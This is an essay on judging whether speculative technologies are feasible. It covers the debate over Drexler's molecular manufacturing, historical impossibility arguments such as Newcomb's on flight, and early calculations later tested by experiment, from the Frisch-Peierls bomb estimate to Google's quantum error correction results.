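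Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, because a machine can be possible before anyone knows how to build it. Smalley also feared that nanotechnology would lose public support because of talk about runaway replicators. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann later criticised such speculation on other grounds.

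### Jones and the case for soft machines

In the Soft Machines article *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, calls *Nanosystems* a carefully written book with no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But he thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology.

Gears and bearings work well when parts are rigid and keep moving once pushed. In a protein-sized machine in water, viscosity overwhelms inertia, molecules batter every part, and nearby surfaces stick together strongly. Cells make use of these conditions. Their components find each other by random motion, and random jolts carry some of their motors forward while chemical energy stops the motors from slipping back. Jones told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he was therefore more optimistic about soft machines, such as those made from DNA, than about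 scaled-down mechanical engineering.

A diamond machine in a cold vacuum would avoid the water and shake less, and Jones accepts that the difficulties would be worst at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Another worry is that the surface atoms of a tiny diamond part would rearrange themselves into graphite. A reply to Jones on LessWrong, *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, gives the counterexample of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its surface, which melts at 270°C and recrystallises without turning into graphite. It also notes that scanning probe microscopes position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. Both points are fair, but adamantane is a finished molecule. A factory would have to strip hydrogen from its workpiece to attach anything new, and the half-built surface might be much less stable.

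Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on diamond mechanosynthesis for many years, answered a later article by Jones. Their reply, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), described several of his points as "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". This is close to Jones's own view, since he concludes that the technology would be far harder to build than its proponents think. He complains that many vital components in *Nanosystems* remain "black boxes" and that the proponents disagree about how to begin. Freitas and Merkle would build in diamond directly, while Drexler's backward chain begins with soft machines. Jones doubts that anyone can get from soft machines to hard ones, even if the design of the finished factory is sound.

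### The committee's answer

Congress changed the wording of the committee's task before the committee began work. Drexler (2010) recounts in *Molecular Manufacturing* that the House of Representatives asked for a study of "molecular manufacturing", and that a nanotechnology business association then persuaded the Senate to substitute "molecular self-assembly", in which components arrange themselves without being steered. Nanotechnology Now quotes Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a major backer of the bill, as saying that neither scientists nor Congress was interested in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The committee answered the question about self-assembly and then chose to address the broader one too.

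Self-assembly, the easier part, was plainly feasible for materials and simple devices, because manufacturers already used it to make them. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, and the more parts a product has, the more likely one is to go wrong. The committee concluded that making very complex objects would take more than simple self-assembly.

The committee accepted that the technical arguments for factories that position molecules used established science, but it found the factories' feasibility hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. It compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 rocket paper and to studies of space elevators that would hang from carbon nanotube cables. The comparison is less favorable than it may seem, because rockets have flown but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee added that a computer model can show that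 a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

The committee concluded that engineers could calculate the range of reactions such a factory might carry out, its error rate, its speed and its thermodynamic efficiency, but could not predict them with confidence. The error rate shows why this distinction matters. Suppose that a part less than half a micrometre across contains ten billion atoms, that each step places one atom, and that a single mistake ruins the part. At one error per trillion steps, 99% of the parts are good, but at one per billion, only about 1 in 22,000 is.

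A calculated reaction rate can plausibly be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The rate of an unwanted reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it, so at room temperature an error of 0.18 electronvolts in that energy changes the rate a thousandfold. Common methods of computational chemistry sometimes get the energy wrong by that much. Drexler proposes using only reactions with a wide energy margin and designing the factory to tolerate faults. This works only if enough reactions have such a margin, which is Smalley's question about the short list again. The committee had no experiments that could answer it.

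The committee made a long-range forecast where it had a trend to extrapolate. It estimated that if the smallest features in chip manufacturing kept halving about every five years, industry would be working at atomic dimensions in about 40 years, but warned that the actual course would depend on factors nobody could predict. It gave no date or probability for Drexler's factory.

It did recommend that funding depend on investigators' ability to produce experimental demonstrations that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". Its suggestions included studies of key principles or components that would be valuable in their own right.

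Proponents had already objected to relying too heavily on experiment. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle argue that nobody develops a Saturn V rocket by accident, so engineers have to analyse complex systems before they can make the parts. They add that researchers can check modelling software against structures that chemists can already make. Both points are right, and they are compatible with the committee's advice, since testing a handful of reactions would show how far to trust the models.

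### How others read the verdict

Drexler told readers to adopt the committee's conclusions as a "rough-draft version of reality". According to his summary, the committee found that the analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, that only experiments could settle the critical ones, and that such research deserved support. Adam Keiper, in The New Atlantis, thought this was fair.

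Drexler's reading of the report seems a little generous. The committee acknowledged that proponents had provided arguments for high speed and low error rates, but that falls short of agreeing that they had addressed the major questions. Drexler also wrote that the Council had called for research explicitly aimed at developing the technology, but the committee's sentence about funding is closer to a condition than to a call. He was right, however, that the committee's criticisms concern work not yet done and that it identified no specific error.

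Keiper reported in early 2010 that no federal research money had gone to even the basic exploratory experiments. Hardly anyone had been paid to look for results, so the lack of them by then was weak evidence against the factory. Drexler and Jones disagree about how much the lack of funding explains the slow progress. Drexler blames the lack of agreement about feasibility and the way forward. Jones says the main reason is the difficulty of the science, and that ordinary nanoscience bears directly on Drexler's proposals whether or not it is funded as molecular manufacturing.

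Open Philanthropy published its assessment, which also appeared as GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), nine years after the committee's. Its staff found no scientific consensus that the technology is feasible even in principle, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. They called their work a shallow investigation and did not examine the technical arguments closely. Mostly they talked to five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers. These five generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix were leading proponents, so the agreement of Jones and Moriarty is stronger evidence.

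The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that only two pages of the Society's report discussed the subject, and that these cited little beyond the Drexler and Smalley letters, one paper and one chemist's opinion.

Estimates of the time required varied widely. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a path, while the other three expected it to take longer. The Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* reports that David Berube had guessed at the National Academies' meeting that it would take at least 50 years.

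### Where the experiments stand

Most of the relevant experiments use a scanning probe microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and can image or shift single atoms. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used one to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, which tested whether a tip can be used to select the molecules that react. Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois had already learned to remove selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and Australian researchers later used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee cited all of this work. The Australian experiment tested atomic placement but not mechanosynthesis, because an electric current removed the hydrogen and ordinary chemical reactions then put the phosphorus in place.

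In 2003 a Japanese group pulled a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical contact alone. In 2008 researchers used a tip to swap individual tin and silicon atoms at room temperature. These experiments test the central idea that force can make and break a chosen bond, but neither used carbon or built anything three-dimensional. In the comments under Jones's post, Moriarty wrote that nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step as *Nanosystems* outlines it, and that he knew of no group trying to, 15 years after researchers at IBM first arranged individual atoms.

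A team at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, came closer in 2025. In a conventional experiment the tip is the tool, and its exact shape is usually unknown. The team instead used molecules of known structure as the tools, fixing them to a silicon surface and bringing the tip to them. A reactive carbon group on the molecule pulled a hydrogen atom off the tip, and the team could do this repeatedly. *Nanosystems* describes a hydrogen-removing tool with the same kind of carbon group, so the experiment tests one of the reactions the factory would need, but not the harder step of adding carbon to a growing part.

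Drexler's preferred route has advanced further, at least in its early stages. In 2006, the year of the committee's report, a paper in Nature introduced DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes containing up to millions of atoms. Protein design has also improved greatly, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. These results support the claim that engineers can design complex molecular objects and have them assemble correctly in water. The step from these objects to stiff machines, which Jones doubts, remains untested.

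Experiments of this kind could not check the factory's error rate directly, because a single microscope making one attempt a minute would need nearly two million years to make a trillion attempts. Experimenters can measure the energies on which the rate depends and compare them with the models, but counting the errors themselves will require machines that are already fast and numerous.

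## Arguments that a technology is impossible

Many impossibility arguments fail because they rule out one way of doing something and conclude that there is no way to do it. For example, Smalley's "fat fingers" argument did not apply to Drexler's machines, because they had no such fingers.

One workable design shows that a technology is feasible, but an argument that it is impossible has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. A single fatal flaw is enough to refute the claim that a particular design works. To refute a claim that specifies only a goal, such as flying, the flaw has to affect every way of reaching that goal.

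### Arguments that cover every design

Nobody can check every possible design individually, so someone arguing that a technology is impossible has to find a feature that all the designs must share and show that nothing with that feature can work.

Conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines, which would run forever and deliver work without fuel. After one full cycle, the machine's parts are back where they started, so they store as much energy as before. The energy delivered during the cycle must therefore equal the energy taken in, which is zero. This argument applies to any arrangement of wheels, magnets or falling water. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such machines, and nobody has since built one that works.

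Sadi Carnot found a similar limit for heat engines in 1824. Suppose an engine turned more of its heat into work than an ideal reversible engine running between the same two temperatures. It could then drive the reversible engine backwards, returning all the heat to the hot side, with work left over. The pair would be producing work using only heat from the cold side, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In modern terms, no engine, including any not yet invented, can convert more than 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Tc and Th are the cold and hot absolute temperatures. Between 800 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 62.5%.

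An argument from conservation of energy must account for all the energy available. In 1903 physicists reported that radium keeps itself warmer than its surroundings, with no visible supply of heat. The energy came from inside the atom, so the law held, but someone who had used the law to argue that a speck of metal could not give off heat for years would have been wrong.

### Newcomb's flying machine

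Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his time, argued that people could not build a useful aeroplane without some great discovery. He made this argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901) and again in an article in The Independent, which Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the second article. A chapter of Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) includes material from both articles.

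Newcomb started from the correct law that multiplying every dimension of a machine by k multiplies its weight by k³ but its wing area by only k². A machine twice the size therefore has eight times the weight and four times the wing area. Newcomb imagined a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. The table works through his example with two added assumptions, that the machine weighs half as much as the button and that each unit of wing area supports a fixed weight. All figures are in multiples of the button's weight.

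| Machine | Own weight | Total weight the wings support | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Doubled in every dimension | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Tripled in every dimension | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Eight originals joined together | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Newcomb saw the same limit in nature, where flying animals get no larger than the condor, which weighs much less than a man. He concluded in 1901 that the first successful flying machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought engineers would need a new metal or a new force to carry even one person.

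Newcomb's law applies only if the large machine is an exact enlargement of the small one, and this is the premise that failed (last row of the table). Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could in effect combine many small machines instead, as he did with his kites. *How to Make Alexander Graham Bell's Winged-Cell Tetrahedron Kite* (Cape Breton's Magazine, 1973) reprints a passage in which he explains that a compound kite has the same ratio of weight to surface as the small kites in it.

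By 1903 Newcomb called Bell's point "quite true" and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout". His only answer was to ask how anyone would apply the combined forces of so many small machines, which is a fair engineering question but not a proof. Yet he ended the chapter by calling his demonstration as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

In 1901 Newcomb asked for a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh close to a ton, but it would be floppy. A wooden frame braced with wire and covered in cloth gets its stiffness from its shape, so a builder who used one needed neither the new metal nor Bell's method.

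The table also assumes that the large machine flies no faster than the small one. Lift grows with the square of speed, and Newcomb himself wrote that a plane moving fast enough would bear any required weight. A machine doubled in every dimension can therefore support itself by flying 41% faster. If the shape stays the same, the power it needs grows by about k^3.5, or 11.3 times, while its weight grows 8 times, so it needs 41% more power per kilogram. This makes flight harder, but much less so than the table suggests, and whether builders could supply the extra power depended on how light they could make an engine. Newcomb discussed steam and electricity, while the Wrights used a petrol engine.

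Newcomb's other objections had similar gaps. He thought that an aeroplane would fall once it stopped moving, and that any engine failure would be fatal. But Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 flights in the 1890s in gliders, which have no engine, and landed safely from nearly all of them, although the last one killed him. Newcomb made a stronger point when he wrote that birds do not prove that people can fly, because a bird carries no passenger. He was also right to reject the argument that past wonders show that anything is possible.

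Newcomb compared flight to the ancient problems of squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians had proved that no construction with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can solve these problems, because each step with those tools can produce only certain lengths. An angle can be trisected if two marks are allowed on the straightedge. Newcomb had no comparable account of what every possible flying machine could do. In 1911 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled his verdict when it reported a long-distance flight that had needed none of the discoveries he had said were necessary.

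### Rutherford's moonshine and Fermi's 10 per cent

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a British Association meeting on 11 September 1933. The Times quoted him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, defends the remark as perfectly reasonable in context because Rutherford was discussing nuclear reactions set off by a beam of protons.

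The energy budget supports that defence. A proton with half a million electronvolts of energy can split a lithium nucleus and release about 17 million electronvolts, more than 30 times the proton's energy. But nearly all the protons lose their energy without splitting a nucleus. If, for illustration, one in a hundred million succeeds, the energy released is less than a millionth of the energy spent.

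This rules out power from proton beams but not from every nuclear reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it, and a reaction that released more neutrons would need no beam to keep it going. Rutherford already knew about neutrons. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the session, describes the neutron as a very powerful weapon of research on the same page as the moonshine remark. He also made the broader claim elsewhere. An editor's note in Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, quotes him as saying that "we are not likely ever to be able" to control commercially valuable atomic energy.

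Newspapers made Rutherford sound even more certain. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in the Otago Daily Times two days after the speech, said that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. By his account, it led him to the idea that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He did not know whether any such element existed. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because a published mass for helium was wrong. In December 1938 he gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. Within weeks he heard that German chemists had split uranium.

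Rutherford may not have believed what he said. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he foresaw a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing its release before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the speech is poor evidence of how well experts judge feasibility, but such a motive is hard to establish.

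Enrico Fermi's dismissal was milder. Early in 1939 Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When the two men asked him why, he said that there was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942.

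One success does little to discredit a forecast of 10%. It would favour a forecast of 50% over Fermi's by only 5 to 1, and it would favour Fermi's over a forecast of 0.1% by 100 to 1. Szilard remembered his disagreement with Fermi as one about caution, which they could have had even if both accepted the 10% figure. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and prepare for it.

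### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

*Profiles of the Future* (1962) divides mistaken dismissals into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. In a chapter reprinted by Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke classes Newcomb's dismissal as a failure of nerve, because earlier writers had published the basic facts of aeronautics.

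The classification seems right about the facts, but "nerve" is an odd word for what Newcomb lacked, since his articles speculate about controlling gravity and travelling between continents at the speed of the planets. He overlooked the more ordinary possibility that a large machine need not be a scaled-up small one. Rutherford's case is mixed, because he knew about neutrons but nobody yet knew about fission.

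Clarke's distinction is most useful for deciding how to review an impossibility argument. A reader in 1903 could have found Newcomb's mistake by comparing his conclusion with the limit he had placed on his own law. But checking an argument in 1933 would not have revealed fission. In such cases the reviewer can only leave some probability for undiscovered facts, as Ord and colleagues do by including a term for unsound arguments in their formula. Clarke applied his labels only to forecasts that had already failed, so they do not show how often dismissals are mistaken.

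### What the stories prove

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, with advanced AI in mind, both use these stories to warn against relying on experts who dismiss a technology. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason for scepticism, "but not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky made a similar case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He and Nate Soares still use the Fermi story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for their 2025 book.

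Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusion but thinks their cases support it less clearly than they suggest. Rutherford's dismissal helped to provoke the discovery that refuted it, and he may have been hiding his real view. Fermi's 10% may have been a good estimate. Ord and Yudkowsky also cite Wilbur Wright's 1908 recollection of telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. Aird points out that Wright may have embellished or misremembered this private remark, or made it in frustration. Yudkowsky adds that Hiroshima surprised most of the world. Aird replies that wartime secrecy makes nuclear weapons an unusual case.

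Aird's more important objection is about how the cases were chosen. Someone looking for expert mistakes could find four whether experts' dismissals are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding them is almost no evidence for either figure. Four cases drawn at random would be much stronger evidence, because the chance that all four are mistakes is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, if experts are right 99% of the time, and about 96% if they are right 1% of the time. Aird also tentatively suggests that the same few cases may be used repeatedly because clearer ones are hard to find.

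One commenter on Aird's post argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard strengthens Ord's case, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to prompt the discovery. Aird accepted that this had some force. The same commenter complained that Aird had found no factual errors and had only speculated about Fermi and Wright. The complaint is too harsh about Fermi, since the 10% figure comes from Ord's own footnote and changes what the story shows. Another commenter replied that listeners are misled whether an expert misjudges the odds or calls a 10% chance "remote", so the distinction makes little practical difference. This is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, as Rabi did.

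Another commenter defended the use of selected examples by arguing that the set they come from may be small. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% did. The arithmetic is right, but it includes only technologies that worked. Someone who hears an expert dismiss a new proposal needs to know how often dismissed technologies turn out to work.

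Suppose experts had dismissed 10 of those 100 successful technologies. If they had also dismissed 10 impossible ones, half of their dismissals would have been wrong. If they had instead dismissed 990 impossible ones, the error rate would have been 1%. The list of 10 famous mistakes is the same in both cases, so the rate can't be calculated without also counting the correct dismissals. One clear mistake is still enough to refute the claim that eminent experts are never wrong.

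Correct dismissals are harder to collect because hardly anyone retells them, but Newcomb's articles contain two. In the first, scientists correctly called an attempt to make rain with dynamite in Texas absurd. Newcomb recalls that Congress paid for the attempt and that enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists. The second is his own dismissal of a proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, on the grounds that no known substance could resist the pressure. Nobody has flown such a balloon yet, but a later success could still prove him wrong.

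To estimate how often arguments that a technology is impossible are wrong, researchers would need a systematic record of forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. They would also have to group the arguments by type. An average that included both the dismissal of perpetual motion and Newcomb's dismissal of the aeroplane would overstate the chance of error for arguments based on conservation laws and understate it for arguments that assume a particular design.

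## Calculations that were later tested: nuclear weapons and quantum computers

Five years before the first atomic bomb exploded, two physicists calculated that one was feasible. In the mid-1990s theorists proved, on certain assumptions, that a quantum computer could keep its errors under control, and an experiment clearly showed the predicted effect nearly thirty years later. Measurements have since shown which parts of these calculations were right, but nobody can yet say which parts of Drexler's calculations for his factory are right.

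### The 600-gram bomb

In early 1940 there seemed to be good arguments that a uranium bomb was not feasible. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going. Mixing in water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split the rare uranium-235, but a slow-neutron reaction takes so long that the bomb would burst after releasing little more energy than ordinary explosive.

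Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, noticed that neither argument applied to fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explains that neutrons arise throughout a lump of the metal but escape only through its surface, so a lump will sustain a chain reaction once it reaches a certain mass, called the critical mass.

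Frisch and Peierls knew from experiments that each fission releases about 2.3 neutrons. But nobody had measured the fission cross-section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons, which is the size of the target a nucleus presents to them. They assumed 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). A neutron would then travel 2.6 cm on average before splitting a nucleus. The critical radius came to 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm, and the critical mass to 600 grams.

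The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kg, according to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025). Both that paper and *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (Pearson, 2024) attribute the error in the original estimate to its cross-section, which was too large. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so the critical mass is inversely proportional to the cube of the cross-section. Using the true value of about 1.2 barns would, on its own, multiply the estimated mass by more than 500. The actual error was a factor of 77 because other simplifications raised the estimate. In particular, Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, which keeps neutrons inside the metal for longer.

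Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls their analysis "fundamentally sound". That is a fair judgement of physical possibility, since an aircraft can carry either 600 grams or 46 kg of uranium. The error mattered more for practical feasibility. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kg 15 months. With the correct cross-section and density, but still without scattering, their formula would have given a critical mass of roughly 200 kg, which would have taken more than five years to produce, and the British government might have lost interest.

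Frisch and Peierls underestimated the bomb's power. They compared it to 1,000 tons of dynamite, while the Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

### What the first reactor could test

The reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942 used natural uranium and neutrons slowed by graphite. It proved that fission could sustain a chain reaction, and it made a second bomb material plausible, because uranium-238 turns into plutonium in a reactor. It did not test the fast-neutron chain reaction that a bomb needs.

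Fermi also combined theory with measurement for the reactor. His team first built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction, and measured how many neutrons each one produced and lost. As they stacked the full-size pile, they tracked the rising neutron count and extrapolated to the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. The pile started as predicted, at half a watt.

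A reactor running at half a watt produced too little power to reveal a problem that appeared in September 1944, when the first large plutonium-producing reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut itself down within hours of reaching high power. Xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons far more strongly than anyone had expected. The reactor recovered because engineers at DuPont, the company that built it, had included about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and the extra fuel could make up for the lost neutrons. A safety margin can therefore cover an effect that the designers left out, if the effect uses up something they provided in excess.

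### The gun and the implosion bomb

A bomb's designers must keep the nuclear material below the critical point and then bring it together quickly. If a stray neutron starts the reaction too soon, the material flies apart before much of it has split. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, first planned to use a gun to fire one piece into another. Frisch and Peierls had earlier proposed joining separate pieces with springs.

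The gun was fast enough for uranium-235, which gives off few stray neutrons. Engineers could fire it repeatedly with ordinary uranium, and Frisch led experiments at Los Alamos that brought pieces of uranium-235 close to the critical point. By the summer of 1945 the laboratory had measured almost everything the explosion depended on. It had enough uranium-235 for only one such bomb, so a full test would have used up the weapon. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without a full test.

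The gun design would not work for plutonium. The first samples, made in a cyclotron, had seemed suitable. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained much more plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. Those neutrons would have started the chain reaction before the gun could bring the pieces together.

The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This helps because, by Frisch and Peierls' reasoning, the critical radius is inversely proportional to density. The critical mass is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. But the squeeze had to be almost perfectly even, and early trials on metal cylinders left them badly twisted. Nobody could calculate with confidence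 how the explosives and the metal would behave together.

Los Alamos tested the complete plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The scientists had bet on the yield, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the result was about 20,000 tons. The army had brought in a steel vessel weighing about 200 tons to contain the plutonium if the explosion failed, but nobody used it.

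Suppose the designers gave the gun-type bomb a 98% chance of working and the implosion bomb 70% (these numbers are invented). A successful test could then raise their confidence by at most 2 percentage points for the gun and 30 for implosion. Testing the gun would also have used up their only uranium bomb, while the Hanford reactors were already producing more plutonium.

### The classical Super

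In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller began to study a much larger bomb that would fuse hydrogen nuclei. In his design, later known as the classical Super, a fission bomb would heat one end of a long tube of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and fusion would then spread along the tube. Participants at a 1946 conference at Los Alamos concluded that the design would probably work.

A flame of this kind spreads only if the fuel releases energy faster than it loses it. Very hot deuterium radiates a lot of energy, and the early calculations left out several of the losses because even ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could not handle the full problem.

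In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition step by hand and found that it would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Tritium is another heavy form of hydrogen, and reactors could make it only by making less plutonium. A new calculation on ENIAC agreed with theirs. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that the flame would probably die out even if the bomb lit it. These more complete calculations corrected those of 1946 without any nuclear test that bore on the design.

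These results undermined one design for a hydrogen bomb. In 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed another, in which a fission bomb would compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller had earlier dismissed compression because he thought it would speed up heating and energy loss equally, but this is not true at very high densities. The United States tested the new design on 1 November 1952, and the explosion released the equivalent of about 10 million tons of TNT. The test proved that the design was technically feasible, but the device was too heavy for an aircraft to carry. It weighed more than 70 tonnes, much of it refrigeration equipment.

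In October 1949 a government advisory committee under J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. The effort succeeded within that time, even though the leading design in 1949 did not work. The probability of reaching a goal can reasonably be higher than the probability that the best existing design will work, because somebody may find a better design.

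### How a quantum computer can correct errors

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and several qubits can be entangled, meaning that their joint state contains information that none of them holds separately. Using these properties, a quantum computer would solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer.

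Qubits are fragile, however. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), by researchers at Google, reports that the best machines with many qubits had only recently reached one error per thousand two-qubit operations, while many applications need fewer than one error per ten billion operations.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability 1%, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A quantum computer cannot use this method directly, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. In 1995 the mathematician Peter Shor got round both problems by spreading one "logical" qubit over several entangled physical qubits and measuring only comparisons between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. These comparisons locate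 errors without revealing the stored information.

The comparisons themselves introduce errors, because the computer makes them with imperfect qubits. According to the threshold theorem, which several groups proved soon after Shor's discovery, enlarging the code can still make the logical error rate as low as desired if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains that above the threshold, encoding adds more errors than it removes. The theorem assumes that errors are mostly local and only weakly correlated between qubits.

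The threshold depends on the code. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) notes that some codes in which qubits interact only with their neighbours need physical error rates of 0.001% or less. The surface code, which uses a square grid, tolerates about 0.75%. A better design relaxed the hardware requirement several hundredfold before the hardware could meet it.

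The size of a surface code is given by its distance, d, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any comparison revealing it. A code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 qubits, and it takes (d + 1)/2 errors to mislead the correction. If p is the physical error rate and p_thr is the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p/p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

Increasing the distance by two therefore divides the logical error rate by Λ = p_thr/p. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) fit this well. The simulated threshold was 0.7 to 0.8%, and at a physical error rate of 0.5%, a distance-17 code had about 15 times fewer logical errors than a distance-3 code. With a threshold of 0.75%, the formula predicts a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17.

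### Google's experiment

The Google researchers tested the formula on a 105-qubit chip called Willow. They stored a logical qubit in codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, and counted how often it was wrong after up to 250 cycles of correction. They averaged the results over nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes in different positions, so that an unusually bad part of the chip would not distort the comparison with the distance-7 code.

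The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step in distance, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. The researchers also predicted this factor, Λ, from the measured error rates of the individual components. The prediction was 2.25 and the experiment gave 2.04 with the same decoding method, so their model captured most of the noise but not all of it.

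To bring the error rate down to one in a million, the code must reduce it from 0.00143 to 0.000001, a factor of 1,430. Each increase of 2 in the code's distance divides the rate by 2.14. Nine increases reduce it by a factor of about 940 and ten by about 2,010, so ten are needed, and the distance has to rise from 7 to 27. Google's researchers calculate the same distance, which takes 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit. The table extends the trend, and its last column assumes that every physical error rate is halved.

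| Distance | Physical qubits | Errors per million cycles | With physical errors halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97 | 1,430 | 89 |
| 11 | 241 | 312 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 449 | 68 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 1,249 | 1.5 | 0.0002 |
| 27 | 1,457 | 0.7 | 0.00004 |

Better qubits help more than additional ones, though the figures in the last column may be too optimistic. When the researchers deliberately added errors, the exponent in the formula was only about 80% of its ideal value, which they attribute to correlated errors. With that lower exponent, halving the physical error rate at distance 27 would reduce the logical error rate by a factor of about 2,400 instead of 16,000.

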